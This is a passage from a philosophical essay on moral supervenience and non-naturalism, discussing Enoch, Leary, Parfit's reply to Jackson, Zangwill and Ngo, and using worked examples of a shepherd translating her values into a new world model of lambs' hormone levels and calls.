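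Bhogal argues that even if utilitarianism is necessarily true, it makes sense to ask what would have happened had it been false, because scientists reason about impossible cases all the time. For example, diamond would have conducted electricity better if it had not been covalently bonded, although it could not have been bonded in any other way. Similarly, population biologists learn from models that allow fractional numbers of rabbits.

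A better explanation is that the basic principles are necessary and that, taken together, they have the form of bridge laws, which take natural facts as input and give moral facts as output. Bhogal accepts that this would explain supervenience, but he asks why the principles have that form. The laws governing electric charge connect it with other physical properties rather than with a separate domain. Basic moral principles might likewise have connected moral properties only with one another, as in "vicious acts are wrong". Two acts could then have been the same in every natural respect even though only one was vicious. The content of the true moral theory does not explain the bridge form either, since the principles would have been bridge laws whichever theory was true. Bhogal says that the claim that the principles form a bridge restates the core idea of supervenience in terms of laws instead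 of necessity. He adds that retreating to normative necessity would not help, because the bridge form would still need an explanation.

### Leary's hybrid properties

Bhogal suggests that non-naturalists look to essences instead. Stephanie Leary had already proposed such an explanation. She posits hybrid properties, whose essences connect them with both natural and moral properties. It is part of a hybrid property's essence that certain natural conditions suffice for having it, and that anything that has it also has a certain moral property.

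For example, suppose the essence of pain includes both that certain activity in the nervous system is enough for pain and that painful experiences are bad. The nervous activity then guarantees pain, which guarantees badness. Badness can remain irreducible, because its own essence does not involve nerves.

Before Leary's proposal, McPherson had warned that explanations by essence tend to suffer from "bruteness revenge", meaning that they explain one brute connection by another. Being adult, being male and being unmarried together define a bachelor, but each property can also combine with others, as in an adult, married man. Likewise, if a hybrid essence joins nervous activity to badness, we can ask why the same activity could not be joined to goodness. A defender could reasonably answer that it makes no sense to ask why a thing has its essence, but a critic can then ask why we should believe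 that any property has an essence of this kind.

In *Hybrid Non-Naturalism Does Not Meet the Supervenience Challenge*, Faraci (2017) argues that the proposal fails. In *Essentialism and Nonnaturalist Normative Supervenience*, Corradini (2017) agrees with Leary that essences can explain supervenience, but thinks that the notion of a hybrid property rests on a mistake about grounding. Rocheleau-Houle reviews most of these proposals and several others, and concludes that non-naturalists have no convincing answer to the challenge.

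### What an explanation adds for a translator

Suppose he is right, and supervenience is a brute fact if non-naturalism is true. The base-to-value function would be just as definite. Two burns with the same base description would still be equally bad, and a translation that valued them differently would still be wrong.

The challenge could matter to a translator indirectly, by changing what she believes. If she gives up non-naturalism for naturalism, she keeps the function. If she follows Rosen and weakens supervenience, she keeps as much of it as she needs to choose between options. She loses the function, and with it the realist's idea of a correct translation, only if she decides that there are no moral facts.

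Moral principles are shorter to state than a brute function from descriptions to moral verdicts. A model that describes situations by twenty yes-or-no features allows 1,048,576 descriptions, and a complete list of verdicts needs an entry for each. "Pain is bad" mentions one feature and applies to half of the descriptions. Like the explorers' principle about suffering, it also covers cases that nobody has met. *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws* makes the related point that principles explain moral facts and support claims about what would have been the case in ways that mere generalisations cannot. Someone who has noticed only that every pain so far was bad has less reason to expect the next one to be bad than someone who knows the principle.

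However, Enoch's explanation does not require the principles to be short or few. A separate norm for every possible act would explain specific supervenience just as well. On Scanlon's theory, for example, a basic truth might be that if an edge is sharp, that is a reason for a certain person in certain circumstances not to press her hand against it. Väyrynen explains that such truths are necessary only if they specify the person and circumstances in enough detail. There might then be a different basic truth for every person and every edge. An agent that wants a short principle therefore needs some reason other than supervenience to think that morality is simple.

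### "Pain is bad" in a new world model

Suppose an agent holds the principle "pain is bad", which happens to be both true and basic. In its old world model, pain was a basic property of people. Its new model describes nervous systems and does not contain the word "pain". To value the states in the new model, the agent has to reason as follows.

1. Whatever is a pain is bad.

2. Events of type N in the new model are pains.

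3. So events of type N are bad.

The principle supplies step 1, which is the same as before the change of model. All the work of translation is in step 2.

That step may be difficult. Suppose researchers discover that the events people call pain have two parts, a signal that the body is damaged and distress at the signal. Everyone the agent had met had both or neither. But a new drug removes the distress and leaves the signal, and a patient who takes it says, quite cheerfully, that his leg still hurts but he doesn't mind. If pain is the signal, his state is bad, and the agent has a reason to give him something stronger. If pain is the distress, or the two together, the principle does not apply to him. The agent can be completely certain that pain is bad and still not know whether to treat him. (A functional definition of pain might help, but the agent would first have to restate pain's role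 in the new model.)

The agent could also reason backwards. If it is sure that all pain is bad and that nothing bad is happening to the patient, it can conclude that he isn't in pain. But this uses a moral judgement about a new case to settle what pain is, when the agent had hoped to get that judgement from the principle.

The agent might also come to doubt that the principle was basic. Perhaps distress was what mattered all along, and "pain is bad" was reliable only because pain and distress had always occurred together. A realist can accept this without supposing that any moral fact has changed. But then adopting a new world model can lead an agent to discover that it had the wrong principle, as well as make the right one harder to apply.

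If pain were a hybrid property, its essence would include the connection that step 2 requires, which would guarantee a correct answer about the patient. To learn that answer, though, the agent would have to find out which natural conditions are enough for pain.

### When only general supervenience is known

An agent might be sure of general supervenience but have no idea which natural properties matter. We can calculate how much this would help for a very small model. Suppose the only natural facts are whether anyone is in pain, whether anyone has broken a promise and whether it is raining, and the model records all three. That gives eight possible descriptions and, if every situation is either bad or not bad, 2⁸, or 256, possible functions from descriptions to verdicts.

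| What the agent knows | Functions that remain possible |
|---|---|
| General supervenience | 256 |
| Any situation that contains pain is bad | 16 |
| Badness supervenes on pain alone | 4 |
| Badness supervenes on pain alone, and any situation that contains pain is bad | 2 |

General supervenience guarantees that one of the 256 functions is correct but eliminates none of them. A function that makes rain bad and pain harmless is still possible. The other claims eliminate most of the functions, but anyone who knows one of these claims knows something about what matters morally.

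McPherson doubts that anyone is in quite this position. He thinks we reach general supervenience by generalising from particular cases, so he would find it puzzling if someone accepted the general claim while remaining agnostic about every specific one. Enoch need not find this puzzling, since he takes the general claim to be a conceptual truth. If McPherson is right, an agent entitled to general supervenience also has some judgements about particular cases, which would be more useful for translation. But the agent made those judgements in the terms of its old model, so it still has to work out what they imply in the new one.

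General supervenience can at least expose an inconsistency. Suppose a vet thinks it would be wrong to leave one whimpering dog without a painkiller but acceptable to leave another without one. If she became certain that the two cases had no natural differences, she would know that one of her judgements was mistaken, but not which.

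## Parfit's account: irreducible normative truths and Jackson's identity argument

Enoch accepts that moral properties exist in addition to natural ones, so he has to explain why the moral ones never differ unless the natural ones do. Derek Parfit hoped to avoid this task. Although he was a reductionist about persons, he defended irreducible moral truths without adding anything to what exists. Frank Jackson instead argued that because moral properties supervene on descriptive ones, never varying independently of them, they are descriptive properties.

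### Truths without a normative part of reality

Parfit (2011) writes in *On What Matters* that "Normativity is either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts". He meant facts about reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of wanting or doing something. On his view, what it was like to be burnt gives a woman who remembers it a reason to want never to feel such pain again, even if she lacks that desire. Parfit thought that nobody can helpfully define "counts in favour of" in other words. A scientist could describe the woman's nerves, feelings and desires completely without mentioning her reason.

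In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) compares these truths with the truths of logic and mathematics. People don't discover them by observation, although someone may have to feel pain to know what it is like. They have no weighty implications about what exists. Mathematicians need not fear that arithmetic is false because there are no numbers, and Parfit thinks that moral philosophers need not fear that nothing is bad because the universe contains no badness. He called this view Non-Realist Cognitivism. The name is confusing because he was a moral realist in the sense used so far. He believed in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and denied only that such truths have to correspond to some part of reality.

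Suikkanen uses a story about creation to show how Parfit differs from other non-naturalists. Suppose God creates all the objects in our world, with all their natural properties. On the usual non-naturalist view, God must still create moral properties and the laws that attach them to the natural ones. On Parfit's view, God doesn't need to create anything more. Once there are creatures in agony, it is true that they have a reason to want it to end, just as it is true that there are four creatures once there are two pairs of them.

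This seems to give Parfit an easy answer to McPherson, who argued that brute necessary connections between very different properties count against non-naturalism. If normative truths describe no extra part of reality, there are no two parts to connect. But we can still ask why agony counts against an act when the colour of the walls doesn't. Nobody has proved that agony is bad from much simpler truths, the way mathematicians can prove that there is no largest prime number.

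Critics also doubt that truths can carry so little ontological commitment. Saying that the Sun has the property of being hot adds nothing to saying that it is hot. Parfit calls such properties "pleonastic" and holds that claims about them have no ontological implications. Reviewing his third volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one critic replies that "is a black hole" and "has the property of being a black hole" also mean the same, yet both make a substantial claim about what exists. The original claim may already carry an ontological commitment, even if rewording it in terms of properties adds none.

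Parfit therefore depends heavily on the comparison with mathematics, where philosophers also disagree about whether truths about numbers require numbers to exist. Mintz-Woo (2017), in *On Parfit's Ontology*, argues against this kind of "ontologically cost-free cognitivism", but recognises that if Parfit were right, naturalism would lose one of its main motives, since normative truths would add nothing strange to reality.

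### Jackson's argument

Jackson set out his argument in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). Applied to wrongness, it has three premises and a conclusion.

(1) Moral properties supervene on descriptive properties.

(2) If so, some descriptive property is necessarily coextensive with wrongness. In every possible world, exactly the wrong acts have it.

(3) Necessarily coextensive properties are identical.

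(4) So wrongness is a descriptive property.

The property in premise 2 is W, the long disjunction of complete descriptions of wrong acts. Jackson originally argued from global supervenience, but the argument works best with strong supervenience. He was not denying that acts are wrong, but if he is right, an act's wrongness is just its having W.

The dispute about whether W is a descriptive property came up in the discussion of multiple realizability. Most non-naturalists focus on premise 3, and Suikkanen surveys their replies, which usually begin with counterexamples. Being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4 seem to be different properties, though only the number 2 could have either. Having three equal sides and having three equal angles also seem to be different properties, though any triangle with one must have the other.

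Jackson and Bart Streumer reply that each pair is a single property described in two ways. Otherwise, they say, there would be absurdly many properties, since we can invent endless predicates that apply to the same things in every world. Non-naturalists answer that only some of these predicates pick out different properties.

Suikkanen thinks neither side should rely on intuitions about triangles. He proposes using Leibniz's law, on which x and y are identical if and only if everything true of one is true of the other. Properties can have properties of their own, as redness has the property of being a colour. So we can ask whether anything is true of wrongness but not of W.

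A naturalist needs a reason to think that wrongness and W are the same property. The best one Suikkanen can find is a theory on which a property is just a function that picks out a set of things in each possible world. Wrongness and W pick out the same acts in every world, so they would be the same function. But a function could also pick out a random collection of objects in each world, and it is odd to call that a property. The theory can't exclude such functions by requiring that the objects have something in common, because having something in common is what it was supposed to explain. It also has to account for remarks such as "Ann prefers kindness over honesty" without treating kindness and honesty as things in their own right.

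Wrongness and W both supervene on natural properties, so a non-naturalist needs some other difference between them. Elliott Sober suggested that necessarily coextensive properties can differ in what they cause. He imagined one machine that detects closed figures with straight sides and another that detects anything with three angles. A triangle sets off both. Sober held that its being a closed, straight-sided figure with three *sides* sets off the first machine, while its being one with three *angles* sets off the second. Suikkanen finds this appealing but controversial, and someone who believes there is only one property here can say that it sets off both machines.

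Non-naturalists more often mention three differences that concern morality directly:

- We can learn by reflection that an act is wrong, once we know a few relevant facts about it. To find out whether it fits one of the descriptions in W, we would have to investigate all its natural properties, including its relations to everything else in the world.
- An act is wrong because of *some* of its features, such as the pain it causes. It has W because it fits a complete description, to which every feature contributes equally. This second "because" is merely logical, as in "grass is green or blue because it is green".
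- Wrongness is normative. It bears on what to do by its very nature, and W does not.

Streumer suggests that these are features of our concept of wrongness and not of the property. Suikkanen calls that a category mistake, but Streumer seems to have a point about the first difference. We can know by reasoning alone that 8 is even, but we need astronomy to know that the number of planets is even, although the number of planets is 8. So how we know something can depend on how we think about it. The second difference is harder to explain this way, because it concerns what makes an act wrong, whatever anyone thinks about it.

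Suikkanen concludes that premise 3 begs the question unless other arguments support it. Non-naturalists already believe that wrongness has features that W lacks, so asserting premise 3 against them assumes that they are mistaken. If a naturalist could refute them with some other argument, Jackson's would be redundant. The only way Suikkanen sees to avoid this problem is to defend premise 3 on grounds that have nothing to do with morality, such as the theory of properties as functions.

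Another of Jackson's arguments is that a separate property of wrongness would be idle. If an act will kill many people and save nobody, that is reason enough not to do it, and its wrongness gives no further reason. Suikkanen replies that W would be just as idle, because the deaths are also reason enough without W. Jackson also asks why only some of the infinitely many disjunctive properties should have a moral counterpart. Suikkanen appeals to ethics to answer that only some disjunctions collect acts that are alike in a morally significant way, such as saving someone, rather than in an insignificant way, such as lasting 28 seconds.

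### Two senses of "same property"

Parfit replies to Jackson that "the same property" has two senses. In the *necessarily co-extensional* sense, properties are the same if they apply to exactly the same things in every possible world. In the *description-fitting* sense, they are the same only if they fit the same description of their nature. Being the only even prime and being the positive square root of 4 are the same property in the first sense but not in the second, because what it is to be the one differs from what it is to be the other.

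In the first sense, premise 3 is true by definition, so Parfit can agree that wrongness is the same property as W. In the second sense, premise 3 is false, because being wrong does not consist in fitting one of the descriptions in W, even if every act that fits one is wrong.

Parfit draws a similar distinction in his reply to David Copp, a naturalist. Suppose that acts are wrong if and only if they undermine the general welfare. Copp says that "this act will undermine the general welfare" and "this act will be wrong" then report the same *worldly* fact, or state of affairs. But they state different *propositional* facts, or true propositions, much as "water is water" and "water is H₂O" do. Copp allows that the proposition that the act will be wrong is not a natural fact. Parfit wanted only this concession, and he declared that their main disagreement was over.

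It is suspicious that such an old disagreement could end so easily. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Parfit treats a dispute about the nature of properties as a linguistic misunderstanding. The objection seems right about Jackson and Streumer. When they heard the examples of numbers and triangles, they replied that there was only one property, not that they were using "property" in a special sense.

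The reviewer also finds the second sense hard to apply to the most basic cases. Parfit thought that our simplest normative concepts, such as the concept of a reason, are indefinable and do not describe anything, so it is unclear which description the property of being a reason should fit.

Other opponents were more accommodating. Peter Railton, also a naturalist, had no objection to the finer sense of "property" as long as nobody treated the extra properties as extra things. Allan Gibbard suggested that Parfit's description-fitting properties might be what he called *concepts* of properties, in which case he and Parfit had little left to disagree about. The reviewer points out that by accepting this, Parfit risks making the distinction between the normative and the natural a matter of how people think about a property, and leaving the world just as the naturalists said it was.

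Parfit could accept part of that, since he never wanted to posit a normative part of reality. But he also held that people who make normative claims can get things right or wrong, and he has to say what getting them right consists in, if not matching the world. The dispute about the word "property" may be largely verbal, but whether some truths cannot be stated in descriptive terms is still a real question.

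### The triviality objection

Parfit also argued that naturalism would deprive moral discoveries of their content. Suppose a naturalist claims that

(N) being right is the same as being an act that minimises suffering.

If (N) is true, being right and minimising suffering are the same property, so calling an act that minimises suffering "right" only repeats that it minimises suffering. At most, (N) gives us the negative information that rightness is not a further property. But someone who learned that acts are right when they minimise suffering would have learned something positive and important. Parfit concludes that claims like (N) cannot be true.

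Naturalists usually answer that the identity of heat with molecular kinetic energy was a great discovery. Parfit replies that "heat" means, roughly, the property that has certain effects, such as melting solids and causing certain sensations. Physicists discovered which property has these effects, but that property is different from the property of having them. Similarly, the Sun's brightness is the property *that makes* the Moon shine, but it is not the property *of making* the Moon shine. A similar discovery in ethics would tell us which property makes acts right. Parfit doesn't object to that, but he insists that the property that makes acts right is not the property of being right.

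The objection assumes that an informative claim such as "acts that minimise suffering are right" must attribute a second property to those acts. Reviewing the first two volumes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mark Schroeder asks why a naturalist should accept this. If the second property is rightness, Parfit has assumed that rightness differs from minimising suffering, which is what he set out to prove. If it is some other normative property, it is a mystery what that could be.

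A review of Peter Singer's collection *Does Anything Really Matter?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises Railton's positive account of what we could learn from (N). On his account, the concept "most reason to do" has a job description: it plays a special role in deliberation, and it clearly applies to some cases. Someone who learns that a natural property fits this job description learns something substantial, even if no irreducibly normative property is involved.

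Parfit would answer that any description of the role rightness plays has to use normative words, and so reintroduces the irreducible property. Functionalist moral realists, including Jackson, deny this because their definitions replace every moral word with a variable. The triviality objection therefore succeeds only if their method fails, and it gives no independent reason to think the method fails.

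Another of Parfit's arguments, the normativity objection, may be better than its reputation. He remarked that heat might have turned out to be a substance but could not have turned out to be a shade of blue or a medieval king, because the concept of heat rules these out. He thought normative concepts rule out every natural property in the same way. Copp objected that rightness obviously isn't a rocket, but it is much less obvious that it isn't, say, conformity to standards that help societies meet their needs.

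Howard and Laskowski (2021), in *The World is Not Enough*, side with Copp on this but see a problem for naturalists who think "right" works like "water". On a simple version of this naturalist view, "right" means whatever property people first attached the word to, and only investigation can show which property that is. So only investigation could show that rightness isn't a yellow rose, which is absurd. A naturalist can reply that the word comes with a description that limits it to kinds of act, but Howard and Laskowski argue that such additions are hard to reconcile with naturalism. If Howard and Laskowski are correct, the concept of badness can rule out some value translations before anyone studies the new model, though the clear cases so far are translations nobody would propose.

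### What a complete description would state

None of this gives an agent a reason to change the base-to-value function. Jackson's argument starts from supervenience, and Parfit can accept everything in it up to premise 3, so both can accept the same function and the same translation. They might still disagree about ethics, but not because they disagree about properties.

Parfit and Jackson do disagree about whether a complete description of the world in a new model would already state the moral facts. The earlier model records only pain, broken promises and rain, so it allows eight descriptions. Any set of these descriptions defines a disjunctive property, which gives 256 properties, counting the empty set and the full one. For Jackson, badness is one of them. Each description belongs to half of the sets, so an agent that has fully described a situation has already determined which 128 of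 the properties it has. If the situation is bad, badness is among them, and on his view the agent has stated the moral fact. For Parfit, the agent hasn't yet stated it, because describing pain, promises and rain is not the same as saying what is bad.

However, Jackson's agent may not know which of the 256 properties is badness. It has stated the moral fact only in the sense that someone who describes every person in a village has described the thief. To identify badness, it would have to study the role that moral words play in people's moral beliefs. Parfit's agent would have to reflect on pain and promises until it recognised a truth such as "pain is bad". Both agents would spend much of their time thinking about cases, and neither could finish by making more observations.

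The two views seem to differ more over whether an agent could give up its moral vocabulary once it had a translation. *Non-Analytical Naturalism and the Nature of Normative Thought* (Laskowski 2015) discusses a dilemma Parfit put to naturalists. *Hard* naturalists say we don't need normative thoughts, because thoughts about natural facts would do just as well, while *soft* naturalists say we do need them. Parfit thought hard naturalism was false and soft naturalism incoherent. In his view, we could need normative thoughts only if there were facts we could not think about in any other way, and naturalists deny that such facts exist.

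Laskowski replies that normative thoughts may have another use. On a view he takes from Tresan, thinking that stealing is wrong might consist of believing that stealing fails to maximise happiness and wanting to avoid failing to do so. The belief is about a natural fact, but together with the desire, it can settle whether to steal. A soft naturalist can then say that we need such thoughts to decide what to do, without supposing that they are about any special facts.

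Someone who sides with Jackson can have a further reason to keep the old words. Suppose an agent translates "bad" into a long list of particle patterns, and the list mistakenly leaves out the patterns that occur when fish are in pain. The agent can ask whether everything bad is on the list as long as it keeps the word "bad", but the question becomes trivial if the list replaces the word, because everything "bad" is then on the list by definition.

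## What supervenience tells someone who has to translate values

An agent that keeps the word "bad" after translating its values can still ask whether its list of bad states is right. According to premise D of the supervenience proposal, the list is right if it agrees with the base-to-value function. But even if premises A to C are all true, the agent can follow D only if it can find out the function's outputs.

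### Counting what remains possible

Suppose a shepherd adopts a new model in which a lamb can be in any of ten states. Pretend that each state is a complete base description and is either good or bad. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label the states good or bad. Supervenience rules out none of them, as with the smaller model of pain, promises and rain.

Suppose she already knows the values of six states. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 functions. For any state she hasn't judged, eight of the 16 make it good and eight make it bad, so her six judgements give her no information about it. If she judges a seventh state, she is left with eight functions and knows no more than before about the other three.

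She would do much better with a moral assumption. Suppose the states are numbered by increasing amounts of a stress hormone in the lamb's blood, and she knows that states 1 to 3 are good and states 8 to 10 are bad. If she assumes that more of the hormone never makes a state better, only five functions remain, because the change from good to bad must come somewhere between state 3 and state 8. If she then learns that state 4 is bad, states 5, 6 and 7 must be bad too, and only one function remains. But supervenience doesn't imply that assumption.

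Supervenience rules out sets of verdicts only when some cases are alike in every base respect. Suppose she has to evaluate 30 lambs, three in each of the ten states. If she could judge each lamb independently, there would be 2³⁰ possible sets of verdicts, which is more than a billion. Supervenience requires the same verdict for lambs in the same state, so it leaves 1,024 sets, fewer than one in a million. But this reduction treats the ten states as complete descriptions. No two real lambs are alike in every base respect, so their complete descriptions would all differ, and supervenience would permit all 2³⁰ sets.

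Supervenience permits some absurd functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that everyone ought always to do what one particular person, say Harold, wants. What Harold wants is a psychological fact, and so a base fact. Two acts that are alike in every base respect are therefore alike in whether Harold wants them, so the principle never treats them differently. Atiq's requirement that base properties be repeatable would make little difference, since it would only mean that people also had to obey an exact duplicate of Harold in exactly similar circumstances.

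### A consistency test

So far supervenience has been a claim about properties. James Klagge distinguished this *ontological* supervenience from *ascriptive* supervenience, which is a claim about judgements. In the encyclopedia's formulation of the ascriptive claim, anyone who believes that two circumstances are alike in all base respects but treats them as morally different makes a mistake.

Suppose a teacher thinks two pupils cheated in exactly the same way, for the same reasons and in exactly similar circumstances, but she blames only one of them. Philosophers could describe her mistake in at least four ways. Her judgement might be false or unjustified, she might be misusing the word "wrong", or she might be acting unfairly by judging this way. If strong supervenience is true, at least one of her beliefs must be false, though it could be her belief that the two cases were alike.

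Ascriptive supervenience provides a consistency test for value translations. If an agent believes that a description in its old model and one in its new model describe the same situation, it must not give them different values, because any situation is like itself in all base respects.

The test applies to particular situations, not to coarse states that each cover many situations. The surgeon can value "the patient lies still" at 9.2 on average and a motionless patient in agony at 2. But once she knows that the patient in front of her is in agony, she fails the test if she values his situation at 9.2 when she thinks of him as lying still and at 2 when she thinks of him as suffering.

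To apply the test, suppose the shepherd's old model described each lamb as either distressed (value −5) or content (value 0). Her new model records whether a lamb's stress hormone level is high or low and whether the lamb is calling. Every lamb she described as distressed had a high level and was calling, and every lamb she described as content had a low level and was silent. The table shows three translations she might consider.

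| State in the new model | Old description | Zero translation | Hormone translation | Calling translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High hormone, calling | Distressed (−5) | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| High hormone, silent | None | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Low hormone, calling | None | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Low hormone, silent | Content (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She might adopt the zero translation because hormones and sounds seem to have no value in themselves. Then, on a cold morning, she finds a lamb calling, with a high level of the hormone. She still thinks of it as distressed and values its state at −5, but her translation gives the same state a value of 0. The test exposes this conflict. If she ignores the conflict, she may buy a heat lamp when she thinks of the lamb as distressed, sell it at a loss after reading the blood test, and then want to buy it back.

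The test doesn't determine how she should resolve the conflict. She could go back to −5, or she could decide that distress never mattered. The second choice would make her values consistent again, but it would be worse for the lamb.

The hormone translation and the calling translation both pass, because each agrees with the old values wherever she had any. They differ on a silent lamb with a high level of the hormone, which might have stopped calling because it called all night and nobody came. Under the hormone translation she should bring it in, and under the calling translation she needn't. If every state must have a value of −5 or 0, there are 16 possible translations, and four of them pass. Of the other two that pass, one counts a state as bad only if the lamb has both features, and the other counts it as bad if the lamb has either.

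### Reasons behind moral differences

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick demanded more than consistency. He also applied his refusal to accept brute moral accidents, mentioned earlier, to comparisons between people, holding that we can't judge an act right for one person and wrong for another unless we can find a difference in their natures or circumstances that is a reasonable ground for different duties.

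Supervenience requires only that things that differ in value also differ in some other way. If one lamb has a red ear tag and another a blue one, supervenience allows the first lamb's state to be bad and the second's to be good. Sidgwick's demand rules this out if the colour of an ear tag isn't a reasonable ground for the difference.

Sidgwick valued this demand as a protection against wishful thinking, because people too easily conclude that they ought to do what they very much want to. Suppose the shepherd prefers the calling translation because it means she doesn't have to look after silent lambs. Sidgwick would have her ask whether any similar person in similar circumstances ought to leave a silent lamb in the cold. If she would blame a neighbour for doing so, she is probably making an exception for herself.

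But Sidgwick didn't think that passing this test proves an act right. Kant seems to have believed that all particular duties follow from a rule of this kind, and Sidgwick compared this to thinking that formal logic is a complete criterion of truth. He observed that nearly all conscientious people could sincerely want everyone to adopt their maxims, yet they continually disagree about what to do. A shepherd who honestly believes that only calling lambs matter would be happy for every shepherd to act on that belief. She also can't settle the matter by asking whether silence is a reasonable ground for leaving a lamb outside, because she and her opponents disagree about that.

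In *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*, Zangwill defends a requirement he calls the Because Constraint. If an act is bad, some natural property makes it bad, and anyone who judges it bad should think that some natural property does. For example, Caligula's act might be bad because he took pleasure in causing pain for its own sake. Someone who judges it bad for this reason doesn't need a theory of why such pleasure is bad.

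As the discussion of grounding showed, facts can guarantee that something is bad without making it bad. Zangwill adds that the feature that makes one act bad may not guarantee that every act with that feature is bad, because some further fact could defeat it in another case. To guarantee badness, a set of base facts must include the absence of every such defeater, even though the badness doesn't depend on those absences. So a bad act has one bad-maker but many sets of facts that guarantee its badness.

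The constraint would help the shepherd if she already knew the bad-maker in one case. If a lamb's state is bad because the lamb is frightened, that is some reason to think another frightened lamb's state is bad too. Zangwill thinks moral argument depends on inferences like this, though they are risky because the new case may contain a defeater. But the constraint implies only that there is a bad-maker, and supporters of the hormone translation and the calling translation can each name one.

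Zangwill does restrict what the bad-maker can be. He argues that 2 + 2 = 4 could not be what makes killing for fun wrong, and that whatever makes something morally good or bad always includes states of mind. If he is right, neither the hormone nor the calling can be the whole of what makes the lamb's state bad, and the shepherd should treat them as evidence of how the lamb feels. That would help, but she would still have to find the lamb's feelings in her new model. Zangwill thinks his restriction is uncontroversial, which seems too optimistic, because it would rule out the view that it is bad when lightning burns down a forest that no creature will ever see.

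In earlier work, Zangwill argued from the constraint that we can know which things have moral properties only by knowing their base properties and the principles that link the two, and that we can know these principles only *a priori*. If he is right, the shepherd could not learn which principle is true by measuring lambs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that law and chess have the same structure. A winning chess move is winning because of something about the position and the rules, and an illegal act is illegal because of something about the act and the law. Yet people learn laws and the rules of chess by experience.

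Zangwill extends the constraint to illegal parking, offside goals and food that isn't kosher, so he can't dismiss these comparisons as irrelevant. A realist could reply that people learn the rules of chess by experience because other people invented them, whereas nobody invented morality. This may be a good reason to treat moral principles differently, but the constraint doesn't imply this claim about where they come from. In any case, the objection gives the shepherd no easier method, because the shepherd can't look up a moral principle the way a chess player can look up a rule.

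### What moral words refer to

The shepherd might try to choose between the translations by asking what her word "bad" refers to. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, argue that any supervenience relation ought to have an explanation. They think philosophers can explain why mental facts supervene on physical ones but can't explain why objective moral facts would. They add that even if goodness is identical to some natural property, a realist still has to explain why the word "goodness" refers to that property and not another.

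The encyclopedia calls this a fair demand but denies that it has anything special to do with supervenience, since every realist needs a theory of what moral words refer to. Zangwill likewise complains that Horgan and Timmons are asking for a semantic explanation. This may give a defender of realism good reason to deal with the question separately, but a translator can't put it off, because she needs to know which function her own moral words describe.

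Horgan and Timmons direct their argument at a kind of realism developed by Richard Boyd. Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth: The Intuitive Argument*, explains that these realists hope to define moral words the way "water is H₂O" defines "water", by discovering what the words refer to. In one version, described in the online summary *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), "right" and "wrong" refer to the natural properties that causally regulate our practices of praise and blame.

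This would turn part of translation into an empirical project. The shepherd could investigate what had caused her to call lambs' states bad. She heard the calls and never saw the hormone, which seems to favour the calling translation. But people recognised water by its look and taste, and "water" refers to the H₂O that causes them. By the same reasoning, "bad" might refer to whatever causes the calls, which could be the hormone, the fear or the cold. She would need to know how far back in the causal history to go, and that history alone may not settle the question.

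Like functionalism, the causal theory faces the Moral Twin Earth problem, because it implies that two communities talk past each other whenever different properties regulate their use of "wrong". *Moore on Twin Earth* replies that the thought experiment is underdescribed, and that once we fill in the details, the twins either agree with us or aren't making moral judgements. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the objection never applied to Boyd's own theory, which places an epistemic condition as well as a causal one on what a word can refer to.

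*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu 2018) gives a version closer to the shepherd's situation. You wake up in hospital after your spaceship has crashed. You consider a trolley problem and feel sure that pushing a man off a bridge would be wrong, even though it would produce more happiness overall. Then a nurse tells you that investigators have traced your ship to C-Earth, where aggregate happiness regulates the use of moral words. The crash must have damaged your moral judgement. Does this settle that pushing him would be right?

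Learning what a word has referred to seems unlikely to settle what to do. You would know more about the history of your vocabulary, but you could still sensibly wonder how to act. Similarly, a linguist might tell the shepherd that "bad", as she had always used it, referred to calling. She could accept this and still worry about the silent lamb.

### Convergence as a kind of realism

Richard Ngo proposes replacing the question of whether there are moral facts with the question of how much people's values converge or diverge as they improve their world models and restate their values in reasonable ways. He calls the convergent end of this scale moral realism and the divergent end moral anti-realism, and he has argued for the divergent end. Both of his examples, introduced in the first section, are about how people think about the self.

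The egoist who came to see personal identity as a matter of degree used to give a weight of 1 to his own future pleasure and 0 to anyone else's. If he now meets someone who is, say, 0.3 him, he might give that person's pleasure a weight of 0.3. The gap between him and a utilitarian, who gives everyone's pleasure a weight of 1 throughout, shrinks from 1 to 0.7. (The figures are only for illustration.)

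In Ngo's other example, two women both rejected coercion but came to disagree about whether using guilt on oneself is a form of it. Both translations pass the consistency test, because each gives every act a single value. Supervenience can't show which woman is mistaken, or whether either is.

This proposal depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Without some restriction, there would always be divergence, because someone can always avoid translating by pretending that the old model is still true and acting on the old values. Ngo expects most people to think it irrational to claim to value people's souls while saying that souls are not a meaningful concept. To explain what makes a translation reasonable, he applies his proposal a second time and asks whether standards of rationality converge as world models improve. If they do, we can define reasonableness by the standards they converge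 on. Otherwise, any translation is allowed.

He is more optimistic about rationality than about morality, partly because results in probability theory and decision theory show how agents with incoherent preferences can lose by their own standards. These results would count against the shepherd who keeps buying and selling her heat lamp. They don't help choose between the hormone translation and the calling translation in the case of the silent lamb, since a perfectly coherent agent could act on either.

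The change of model that most led Ngo to take moral convergence seriously comes from decision theory. An agent usually thinks of itself as making a choice for one individual. In functional decision theory, it thinks of itself as choosing the output of a function that many agents may be running. A selfish agent that reasons this way can act much more like an altruist. But it may still care only about itself, and its conduct might change again if it met agents that reasoned differently.

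Most moral realists would not accept convergence as a substitute for truth. They think an answer can be correct even if nobody ever reaches it, and that everyone could converge on a mistake. Suppose after centuries of better biology all shepherds settled on the calling translation, because people respond strongly to cries and hardly at all to silence. On Ngo's definition, this agreement would count towards realism. Other realists would say the silent lambs might still be suffering.

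These realists can still treat convergence as evidence. If people who began with very different values and world models all arrived at the same answer, its truth could explain their agreement. But so could a shared human psychology, which would be hard to rule out without non-human inquirers.

Ngo's question has the advantage that people can begin to answer it. The shepherd can work out how her values would change if she believed that lambs have no feelings, or that silent lambs are often the most frightened, and compare her conclusions with other people's. Believing that a correct answer exists gives her no comparable procedure. But if "correct" in premise D meant only "what reasonable translators converge on", the argument would no longer depend on supervenience.

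### Consistency without moral facts

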